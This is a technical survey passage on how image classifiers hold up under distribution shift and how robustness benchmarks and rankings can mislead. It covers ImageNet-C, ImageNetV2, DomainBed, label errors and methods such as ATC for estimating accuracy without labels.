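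The gains were also small. EfficientNet-L2 reduced the expected accuracy gap on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Some standard models, such as GoogLeNet (+1.0) and a wide ResNet-101 (−0.9), deviate from the curve by almost as much without extra data. A one-point gain for a single model is therefore weak evidence, and the case for more data depends on the same pattern appearing across several models and test sets.

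Taori and colleagues tested whether quantity alone was responsible by training networks on subsets of ImageNet, with between half and 1/32 of the images, or with 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Smaller training sets lowered accuracy but didn't move the models off the curve. This makes variety a plausible explanation, since a random half of ImageNet contains the same kinds of photograph as the whole. The experiment doesn't prove that variety is responsible, because it used no training set larger than ImageNet, and the larger datasets also differ in labels and sources.

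### Real blur and drawings

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reported a result more favourable to synthetic tests. The study compared errors on 1,000 blurry photographs collected from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes, with errors on ImageNet-C's four blurs.

They also introduced DeepAugment, which passes training images through a network built to compress or enlarge images. Random changes to the network's weights and internal signals produce distorted images that usually still show the same object.

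| Network and training | Clean error | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |

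ImageNet-21K is a larger collection of about 14 million labeled images. Hendrycks and colleagues tested ten networks, whose rankings on simulated and real blur have a Spearman correlation of 0.95.

The last row is the best evidence that robustness to simulated blur carries over to real blur. This network has a slightly higher error rate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on clean images but a seven-point lower one on real blur, so better accuracy on clean images can't explain the improvement.

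However, the benefit is smaller on real blur than on simulated blur. The same network gained about 20 points on the simulated images, almost three times its gain on real ones. AugMix gained about 11 points on simulated blur and four on real blur, while the larger ResNet-152 gained seven and four. A reader of the ImageNet-C results would therefore prefer AugMix to the larger network, even though the two gained about the same on real blur.

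Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar benefit on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut a ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 53.2%, with almost no change in its error on ordinary photographs of those classes. Pretraining the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K cut its error only to 62.8%. Pretraining a ResNeXt-101 on a billion Instagram photographs cut its error from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram has many artistic images, so the model may have already seen renditions in pretraining.

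Data augmentation helped much less on two other natural shifts in the same paper. In one test, networks identify types of business from Google Street View images of storefronts. A ResNet-50 trained on images from the United States, Mexico and Canada had an error of 27.2% on similar images and 56.7% on images from France. AugMix lowered the French error only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Older images and a different camera had little effect on any of the networks. On a clothing dataset with changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and occlusion, no method did substantially better than expected from its performance on the source data.

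### Where the two studies disagree

The two groups' measurements are largely compatible. Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their comparison. A ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, which confirms that the gain is real, but it had none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

The correlation between corruption robustness and effective robustness on ImageNet-R depends on the models compared. It was 0.35 across all the non-standard models, but 0.76 among models with robustness interventions other than adversarial training.

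The two groups disagree mainly over how far to generalise. Hendrycks and colleagues call the gains on blur and renditions a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. Taori and colleagues argue that an average over many corruptions isn't a comprehensive measure of robustness, although particular corruptions may predict particular natural shifts.

The second position fits the combined results better. Real blur is close to simulated blur, and renditions change textures, which augmentation also distorts. French storefronts differ in architecture and design, which none of the augmentations imitate. The storefront and clothing results are good evidence against using a corruption score as a general measure of natural robustness. But Hendrycks and colleagues disproved the stronger claim that augmentation can't help with natural shifts, and they too recommend testing on several kinds of shift.

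### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues extended the comparison beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to vision transformers, and plotted shifted accuracy against source accuracy. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line explains after a change of scale:

| Source data | Shifted data | What changed | R² | Models |
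|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Repeated collection | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | Repeated collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Images from another benchmark | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C fog | Simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C brightness | Simulated brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
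| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Repeated collection | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects, altered | Lighting and texture of rendered objects | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW-WILDS | FMoW-WILDS, later years | Date and region of satellite images | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, pretrained models | New camera locations | Angle, lighting and background | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models without pretraining | New camera locations | Angle, lighting and background | 0.536 | 63 |

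Most of the fits are very close, for both synthetic and natural shifts. On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, its training settings or the amount of CIFAR-10 training data moved it along the line but not off it. Checkpoints saved during training followed the same line, with an R² of 0.99. Where this holds, choosing the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy is sound.

Shifted accuracy was much lower than source accuracy but still highly predictable from it. Classical theory limits the difference between the two accuracies by some measure of distance between the two distributions. Such a limit predicts shifted accuracy precisely only when the two accuracies are nearly equal, so it can't explain the tight linear fit.

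### Why the probit scale straightens the trend

A straight line fitted to ordinary percentages eventually predicts impossible values, because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. The lines fitted to CIFAR-10.1 results in 2018 and 2019 both predict a CIFAR-10.1 accuracy below zero for a model with 40% on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues therefore convert both accuracies with the probit function, Φ⁻¹. Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and the probit finds the z for a given probability.

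Suppose that a shift lowers every model's probit value by 0.5:

| Source accuracy | Probit value | Value after the shift | Shifted accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.1% | 0.5 | 0.0 | 50.0% | 19.1 points |
| 84.1% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 15.0 points |
| 93.3% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 84.1% | 9.2 points |
| 97.7% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 93.3% | 4.4 points |

The loss is the same for every model on the probit scale, but in percentage points it shrinks as models improve. This matches the pattern on CIFAR-10.1, where the best models also lost the fewest points. The logit scale that Taori and colleagues used has a similar effect.

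### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model in which the probit line follows from the assumptions. It has two equally common classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, and each example has d features.

1. In the source data, the features x of an example form a bell-shaped cloud centred on yμ, with variance σ² in every direction. The two classes are therefore two round clouds on opposite sides of zero.

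2. A linear classifier with weights θ computes the score θ·x and predicts the class from its sign. For examples with y = 1, this score has mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖. The other class is the mirror image.

3. The classifier is right whenever the score has the correct sign, so its source accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). Taking the probit leaves m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖), the distance between the class mean and the decision boundary in standard deviations.

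4. The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ and σ with γσ. Here α stretches or shrinks the distance between the classes, γ changes the spread, and Δ is a random direction of length 1. (This β is a constant, unrelated to the baseline curve.)

5. The probit of the shifted accuracy is then:

m′ = (α/γ) · m + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

6. The last fraction, θ·Δ/‖θ‖, measures how closely the classifier's weights line up with the random direction. With many features, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so the fraction is typically about 1/√d. With 100,000 features, it is about 0.003.

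This leaves a line with slope α/γ. In one simulation, Miller and colleagues set α to 0.7 and γ to 1. A classifier with 84.1% source accuracy has a probit of 1, which falls to 0.7 after the shift, giving 75.8% accuracy. For a classifier with 97.7% source accuracy, the probit falls from 2 to 1.4, giving 91.9% accuracy. Nearest-neighbour and random-feature classifiers also followed the line in the simulation, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

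Step 6 assumes that the shift is unrelated to the classifiers. If an adversary chooses Δ after seeing their weights, θ·Δ can be large and differ greatly between models. Pretraining can also break the assumption by giving a model information about the direction of the shift, and the model may then fall above the line.

### How a change in covariance breaks the line

The round clouds in the Gaussian model are unrealistic, because some features of real images vary much more than others. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. With a general Σ, the probit of source accuracy is:

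m = θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ)

Adding independent noise of variance s² to every feature changes it to:

m′ = θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²)

The effect now depends on which features a classifier uses. Suppose one feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. A classifier that uses either feature alone has m = 2 and 97.7% source accuracy.

Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the first classifier's m to 2/√2, or about 1.41, and its accuracy to 92.1%. It lowers the second's m to 0.2/√1.01, or about 0.20, and its accuracy to 57.9%. Since their source accuracies are identical, no single line relating source accuracy to accuracy under noise can fit both.

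If the shift instead doubles every variance, both classifiers fall to 92.1%. More generally, multiplying the whole covariance matrix by a constant changes m by the same factor for every classifier, so the classifiers still fall on a line.

Miller and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10. With Gaussian noise added independently to each pixel, the linear fit had an R² of 0.44. With noise that had the same covariance as CIFAR-10's images, R² rose to 0.93. Fine detail in photographs varies much less than broad patterns do, so independent noise probably does the most harm to networks that depend on fine detail. This fits the earlier finding that training with noise makes networks less sensitive to high frequencies.

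The explanation is incomplete, since fog also changes an image's covariance, yet its linear fit on CIFAR-10-C has an R² of 0.990. Miller and colleagues also found that the linear fit was closer on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C for every corruption, and they don't explain why.

### Hospital images and inverse trends

Camelyon17-WILDS is a serious exception among natural shifts. Its task is to decide whether a small image of breast cancer tissue contains tumour. The shifted images come from a hospital that isn't in the training data and uses different staining and imaging methods. Among models with 95% source accuracy, accuracy on the shifted images ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Miller and colleagues still found large differences after averaging ten training runs per model. Strong data augmentation reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

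A model with higher source accuracy can even have lower accuracy on shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, explain how this can happen when a feature helps on the source data but misleads on the shifted data. Suppose an object's shape identifies its class in 85% of both source and shifted images, while its background does so in 95% of source images but only 40% of shifted ones. A model that always uses shape scores 85% on both. One that uses the background for a random half of the images and shape for the rest scores 90% on the source data and 62.5% on the shifted data.

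Their main experiment used ten DenseNet-121 networks that differed only in their random starting points. The researchers kept each network's internal features fixed and retrained its last layer for one to ten epochs with ten new random seeds, which produced 1,000 classifiers. They also trained sets of 24 last layers together with a penalty for relying on the same features:

loss = classification loss + λ · Σ gᵢ · gⱼ, summed over pairs of classifiers

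Here gᵢ is the gradient of classifier i's highest class score with respect to the features, which shows how sensitive that score is to each feature. The product is large when two classifiers are sensitive to the same features in the same way, so the penalty encourages their sensitivities to differ.

With ordinary retraining, accuracy on the shifted data tended to fall as source accuracy rose, though source accuracy varied only slightly. The pattern was clearer among the more varied classifiers, where shifted accuracy rose with source accuracy and then fell.

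Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because they compared too narrow a range of models. When they kept only the classifiers with ten epochs of ordinary retraining and put all ten networks on one plot, the downward trends disappeared. The plot showed a vertical band of models with similar accuracy on the source data but very different accuracy on the shifted data.

The varied classifiers came from a method designed to produce unusual solutions, so they don't show how often this trade-off arises in ordinary training. Teney and colleagues also ran experiments with standard methods, which are more relevant to that question, and found inverse trends to different extents on four of five other datasets. On WildTime-arXiv, another dataset of arXiv papers from different years, and waterbirds, where backgrounds can mislead a bird classifier, the epoch with the best source accuracy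 often didn't have the best shifted accuracy, so stopping training there would lose accuracy on the shifted data.

This doesn't contradict the tight line for checkpoints on CIFAR-10.2. Whether source accuracy is a good guide depends on the shift:

| Pattern across models | Likely situation | What choosing by source accuracy achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift | Finds a good model for the shifted data |
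| Vertical band | The source data allow several solutions that fail differently | Leaves the choice almost to chance |
| Low horizontal line | The shift is too severe for any of the models | Makes little difference |
| No clear trend | Several solutions, with varied source accuracy as well | Gives unreliable results |
| Falling line | Source accuracy rewards misleading features | Picks worse models |

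The first four patterns come from an earlier large study that Teney and colleagues discuss. A researcher can tell which pattern applies only by measuring accuracy on the shifted data, which requires labels.

### Pretraining and the choice of source test set

Pretraining on ImageNet affects different practical tasks differently. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet by continuing to train them on the new task's data. For satellite images, the fine-tuned networks had higher source and shifted accuracy than networks without pretraining, but they stayed on the same line. For wildlife cameras, they followed a different line, which also depended on the weight decay setting used in training. One possible reason is that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps with a new camera position but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

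Hendrycks and colleagues reported that pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised mean average precision on the clothing dataset from 77.6 to 80.8 for source images and from 55.1 to 58.3 for shifted ones. The 3.2-point gain on each is useful, but the gap between them stayed at 22.5 points.

Pretraining also makes it less clear what "source accuracy" means. Some ImageNet models can classify CIFAR-10 images without training on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet contains its classes. When Miller and colleagues tested these, the models formed their own line, closer to equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They hadn't learned the peculiarities of either test set, but they still did somewhat worse on CIFAR-10.2. This suggests that the usual gap comes partly from training on CIFAR-10 and partly from CIFAR-10.2's images being harder for current models.

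Effective robustness can be misleading when models have different training data. Suppose that a model trained on either of two datasets, A and B, has half the odds of being right on the other. A model trained on B scores 80% on B and 66.7% on A. If a researcher treats A as the source, the curve for models trained on A predicts 50% on B, so the model appears to have 30 points of effective robustness, but only because it was trained on B. If the researcher instead treats B as the source and uses the curve for models trained on B, the model's effective robustness is zero.

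This problem affects comparisons between ImageNet models and models trained on web data. CLIP, for example, learned from images and captions collected from the web and can classify CIFAR-10 images from written class names. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models this way, and both were slightly above the usual CIFAR-10 line but below the line for ImageNet models not trained on CIFAR-10. They could be above the usual line because they learned better general features, because they weren't trained on CIFAR-10, or because some of their web images happen to resemble the test set.

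Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by using several source test sets, including one that resembles each model's training data. A surplus that appears with ImageNet as the source but disappears with a web-based test set would point to training data rather than a better method. This check is difficult for web-scale models with undisclosed training data. The LAION-C paper questions whether ImageNet-C's corruptions are still unfamiliar to these models for the same reason.

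## Sampling error, tuning and other reasons a ranking can mislead

A trend across hundreds of models can be reliable even if each score is off by a point. Ranking the models requires more precise scores, because neighbouring models often differ by less than a point. Recht and colleagues calculate that a model with 90% accuracy on the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1 has a 95% confidence interval of 88.6% to 91.3%. If researchers drew many such test sets from the same source and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

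### Two models on the same images

Shake-Shake with Cutout scored 93.0% on CIFAR-10.1, and another network, Shake-Drop, scored 92.3%. The difference is about 14 of the 2,021 images.

If each model had its own random set of 2,021 images, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.930 × 0.070 / 2,021 + 0.923 × 0.077 / 2,021) = 0.0082, or 0.82 points

The 95% interval for the lead would then be 0.7 ± 1.6 points, which includes zero. The lead would have to be about 33 images for the interval to exclude zero.

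This calculation is too pessimistic because both models classified the same images. An unusually hard set lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. McNemar's test allows for this by using only the images that exactly one model gets right. If b is the number that only Shake-Shake with Cutout gets right and c the number that only Shake-Drop gets right, then:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

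If the models are equally accurate, each of these images is like a coin toss, and z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. The published accuracies fix b − c at about 14 but don't reveal b + c, so the counts in this table are invented:

| Images only one model gets right | Only Shake-Shake with Cutout | Only Shake-Drop | z | Probability of a lead this large by chance |
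|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27 | 13 | 2.21 | 3% |
| 100 | 57 | 43 | 1.40 | 16% |
| 200 | 107 | 93 | 0.99 | 32% |

The same 14-image lead is fairly good evidence if the models disagree on 40 images and weak evidence if they disagree on 100. With 100 disagreements, the lead must be at least 1.96 × √100 = 19.6 images, which means a split of 60 to 40, or a lead of one percentage point. An exact version of the test, which uses coin-toss probabilities instead of a bell curve, requires 61 to 39.

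A ranking of 30 models also involves 435 pairwise comparisons, so even if all the models were equally accurate, a test at the 5% level would show a significant difference for about 22 pairs. The test also compares only two trained networks, so it doesn't account for the variation between training runs, which was large on HANS.

The corrupted test sets have more sampling error than their size suggests, because they reuse the same photographs. CIFAR-10-C's 750,000 images, for example, come from only 10,000 photographs. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error would be 0.1 points if all the images were independent, and 0.9 points if a model always got every version of a photograph right or every version wrong. The actual margin is somewhere in between. HANS has a similar problem, since its 30,000 sentence pairs come from 30 templates.

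### Tuning on the shifted test set

Researchers who use accuracy on the shifted test set to choose a network's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), when to stop training or which method to publish are using that set as validation data. The winning score is then likely to be too high.

Part of the excess is luck. Suppose a researcher trains 20 equally accurate versions of a network, and any two of them disagree on 100 CIFAR-10.1 images. The difference between two versions' scores then has a standard deviation of 10 images, so each version's score has a standard deviation of 10/√2, or about 7, images. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version's score will be about 13 images too high on average, which is nearly the whole lead of Shake-Shake with Cutout over Shake-Drop.

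Tuning can also find settings that really are better for that shift. The score is then accurate for the shift but misleading for a user who has no labeled data from it, because that user couldn't have found those settings.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 74 papers that measure an additional property such as robustness or fairness. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve the property they measured, but 59 of the 74 made no recommendation on how to use the measurements during development.

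### DomainBed's three selection rules

The selection rule can change which method ranks first. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested this with DomainBed, a collection of image datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained each network on all but one domain and measured its shifted accuracy on the domain left out.

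They compared nine training methods on seven datasets. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every training domain. In Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain.

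| Selection rule | Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one domain out | Each training domain in turn, after training on the others | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
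| Oracle selection | Held-out examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM scores a point below ordinary training when both are tuned on the training domains, but slightly above it when both are tuned on the test domain (oracle selection). Comparisons mislead most when a paper mixes these rules. If it tuned IRM on the test domain and ordinary training on the training domains, it would report 69.2% against 67.0%, a lead of 2.2 points, although IRM never leads by more than 0.3 points when both methods use the same rule. Under each of the three rules, no method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point.

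DomainBed's oracle selection was also fairly strict. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 evaluations on the test domain per method and considered only the final checkpoint. A researcher who also uses shifted accuracy to choose when to stop training has many more chances to pick a score that is high by chance. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, a 2023 paper on another training method, objects that oracle selection favours methods with more hyperparameters and training tricks, because there is more to tune.

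Researchers can be tempted to look at the test domain because validation on the training domain can favor models that do badly on the test domain. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that this often happened with checkpoints that had high validation accuracy, and attributes it to misleading correlations in the validation data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses training-domain validation to keep the comparison fair, but acknowledges that it may not be the best guide.

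Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend treating the selection rule as part of the method, and they consider a method without one incomplete. They also say papers should clearly label results from oracle selection and state how access to the test domain was limited.

### A lead at one degree of shift

A method can also win at one strength of a shift and lose at the next. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added Gaussian noise at ten strengths to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained networks on clean digits and the weakest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 other methods. For each method, they took the three of 20 networks that did best at noise level 4 and tested them on stronger noise:

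| Network | Method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, four layers | CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small, four layers | Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Small, four layers | Ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Spectral Decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |

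CAD, which tries to remove information about the training domain from a network's features, is 0.9 points ahead of Mixup at level 4 and 5.4 points behind at level 5. The lead at level 4 is within the variation between networks, so it is safer to call them tied there. But a tie can also mislead, because it may not hold at other levels. For example, with a ResNet-50, Spectral Decoupling (which penalises large output scores) leads ordinary training by 0.4 points at level 4 and by 21.7 at level 6.

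The ranking also depends on the network. Mixup does much better than ordinary training with the small network but much worse with the ResNet-50.

Selecting networks by their accuracy at level 4 probably inflates the scores there, which may account for some of the fall at level 5. The selection rule also affects which method looks best. When the researchers instead chose each method's networks by accuracy at their worst level, CAD did best at the strongest noise.

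High accuracy under a strong shift doesn't guarantee high accuracy under a mild one. Training on strong noise helped with all the milder levels, but training on strongly rotated digits could reduce accuracy on slightly rotated ones. The researchers also made CIFAR-10 images darker and noisier to imitate low-light photographs. Adding the darkest version to the training data lowered accuracy under milder changes and even on clean images.

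The usual scores for ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C average over five severities, so they can hide a change in ranking between mild and severe corruption. A model with accuracies of 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, from mildest to most severe, has the same average as one with 70%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 50%, but a user who expects only mild corruption should prefer the first model.

### Duplicates, wrong labels and resizing

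Errors in a test set distort a ranking most when they affect some models more than others. For example, near-duplicates of training images raise the scores of networks that memorise their training data.

In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) found 286 CIFAR-10 test images with a near-duplicate in the training set and another 39 with one in the test set. Recht and colleagues counted about 800 near-duplicates. The counts differ partly because what qualifies as a duplicate is a matter of judgment. A ResNet-110 made no errors on the test images with duplicates in the training set, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the whole test set.

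Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates with new images and tested six networks. Error rates rose by 0.41 points on average, and only two networks swapped places. A Wide ResNet went from 3.89% to 4.25%, and a DenseNet from 3.90% to 4.20%. On 10,000 images, the Wide ResNet went from one fewer error than the DenseNet to five more, and both differences are far too small to support either order. The duplicates therefore had little effect on this ranking. CIFAR-10-C contains the same duplicates.

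Wrong labels are more common in ImageNet than in CIFAR-10. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a network's predictions to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged image to five Mechanical Turk workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. They found 54 errors in CIFAR-10's test set (0.54%) and 2,916 in ImageNet's validation set (5.8%). An expert review of images that the network hadn't flagged suggested that the share in ImageNet is closer to 20%, though many of those images show objects from more than one class.

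Correcting or removing the label errors left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. But on the 1,428 images where most workers agreed on a different label, the order nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the systematic mistakes in ImageNet's labels, such as regularly confusing two similar animals.

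This reversal may exaggerate the advantage of smaller networks. The corrected labels came from a ResNet-50's predictions, and the 1,428 images are those where people agreed with these predictions, which favours networks that make similar ones. These images are also only 2.9% of those left after excluding images without a clear label, and that share would have to reach about 9% before ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 overall. ImageNet-C repeats every wrong label in all 75 versions of the validation set, so its millions of images do not average these errors out.

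The software versions used to test a model can also change its score. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, found that different versions of two software libraries changed the same model's ImageNet accuracy by up to 0.16 points, or eight of their 5,000 test images. They suspect small differences in how the libraries resize or otherwise prepare images. They don't expect this to affect the ranking, but it could reverse the order of two nearly tied models.

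### Averaging several test sets

When methods are ranked by their average over several datasets, the ranking depends most on the datasets where the methods differ most. DomainBed's oracle results show how one dataset can determine which method ranks first. MMD and CORAL both train a network to produce similar features in every domain.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Average of all seven datasets | Average without Colored MNIST |
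|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 63.4% | **69.4%** | 70.4% |
| IRM | 70.2% | 69.2% | 69.0% |
| CORAL | 57.6% | 69.1% | **71.0%** |
| Ordinary training | 58.5% | 68.9% | 70.7% |

MMD has the highest average score across the seven datasets. Without Colored MNIST, CORAL leads, MMD is fifth of the nine methods, and IRM falls from second place to last. The nine methods' scores span 12.6 points on Colored MNIST but 0.4 on a dataset of rotated digits, so the rotated digits have almost no effect on how the average ranks the methods.

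HANS could dominate an average in the same way. Suppose training method A beats method B by two points on CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C and OGBN-Arxiv, but loses by ten on HANS. B's average is then 0.4 points higher. Rescaling each score so that random guessing scores zero would increase B's lead, because it doubles the gap on HANS and barely changes the others. Averaging ranks would put A first, but would treat a gap of 0.1 points the same as a gap of ten.

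### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench is a public leaderboard meant to control some of these problems. It ranks image classifiers by accuracy under adversarial attack and, in separate tables, under the standard corruptions. The corruption score is the usual mean accuracy, and a breakdown by corruption type and severity is also available.

The rules in the paper admit only models that meet three technical conditions:

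- Small changes to the input generally change the output smoothly enough to give non-zero gradients, which many attacks need.
- The model always gives the same output for the same input.
- The model doesn't run an optimisation procedure while classifying an image.

These conditions are mainly meant to prevent a model from looking robust just because standard attacks don't work on it. The third condition also excludes some methods that adapt to the test data.

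A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the model's weights, so that Croce and colleagues can run the evaluation themselves. They temporarily accept results without the weights but mark them "unverified". The leaderboard also highlights models trained on extra data. For ImageNet, the researchers test every model on the same 5,000 images, but each model may use its own resolution and cropping, which they treat as part of its design.

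RobustBench runs the same evaluation on every model, which removes many accidental differences between papers. But its scores don't show how a researcher chose the submitted model. CIFAR-10-C is public, so someone could try hundreds of settings on it and submit the model that scored highest. Croce and colleagues also warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in use.

### What a ranking should report

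A ranking should give the number of test examples and a confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between neighbouring models, based on their answers to the same examples. With the invented split of 57 to 43, Shake-Shake with Cutout would lead by 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.7. Because the interval includes zero, the two networks should share a place. A ranking of training methods also needs several training runs of each method.

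Readers also need to know how the researchers chose each model, how many settings they tried and whether they checked accuracy on the shifted data before the final test. If they checked it early, a second shifted set that was not used to choose the model gives a fairer score.

A ranking should list scores separately for each test set and severity, with the file version, image preparation and any extra training data. It must also include the split used for OGBN-Arxiv and distinguish mCE from relative mCE for ImageNet-C. The most useful addition would be each model's prediction for every test example, which would let anyone run a paired test on two models or recalculate the ranking after someone corrects the labels.

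## Estimating shifted accuracy without labels

Every comparison so far has relied on correct labels for the shifted data. People who deploy a model usually have plenty of new examples but few labels, because labeling takes time and money. Several methods therefore try to estimate a trained model's shifted accuracy, without changing the model, from labeled source examples held out from training and unlabeled shifted examples.

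### Average confidence

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(j) = exp(z(j)) / Σ exp(z(k))

A model's confidence in its answer is the highest probability it assigns to any class. A model is calibrated if it is right on 70% of the examples where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy, so the simplest estimate of shifted accuracy is the model's average confidence on the shifted examples.

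Average confidence overestimates accuracy when a model is overconfident, and a model calibrated on source data rarely stays calibrated after a shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues found in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that average confidence differed from true accuracy by 16.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 24.6 on ImageNet-C. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant chosen on source data, reduced these errors to 11.9 and 8.5 points.

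Another correction, difference of confidences, starts from the known source accuracy:

estimated shifted accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average shifted confidence)

This works if the model is overconfident by the same amount on both sets.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts confident answers instead of averaging them. It has two steps:

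1. Choose a threshold t so that the share of source examples with confidence above t equals the source accuracy.
2. Keep t fixed and estimate shifted accuracy as the share of shifted examples with confidence above t.

Suppose a model is right on eight of ten source examples. The invented confidences below show the calculation:

| Data | Confidences | Average | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 | 86.3% | 8 of 10 |
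| Shifted | 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.85, 0.78, 0.72, 0.68, 0.61, 0.55, 0.47 | 75.0% | 5 of 10 |

The ATC threshold must have eight source confidences above it, so 0.75 works. ATC then estimates a shifted accuracy of 50%. Average confidence gives 75%. Difference of confidences subtracts the drop in average confidence from the source accuracy, which gives 80 − (86.3 − 75.0) = 68.7%. We would need labels for the shifted data to tell which estimate is closest.

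ATC can estimate accuracy correctly even if some answers above the threshold are wrong, as long as an equal number below it are right. This balance holds on the source data and must also hold on the shifted data.

The table gives average errors, in percentage points, for Garg and colleagues' image networks with temperature scaling. "Disagreement" estimates the error rate as the share of examples on which two networks trained from different random starts give different predictions.

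| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 6.89 | 6.07 | 4.77 | 3.02 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic | 11.91 | 11.08 | 6.55 | 4.25 |
| ImageNet, natural | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet, synthetic | 8.51 | 7.90 | 6.32 | 2.53 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.11 | 25.73 | 23.53 | 14.49 |

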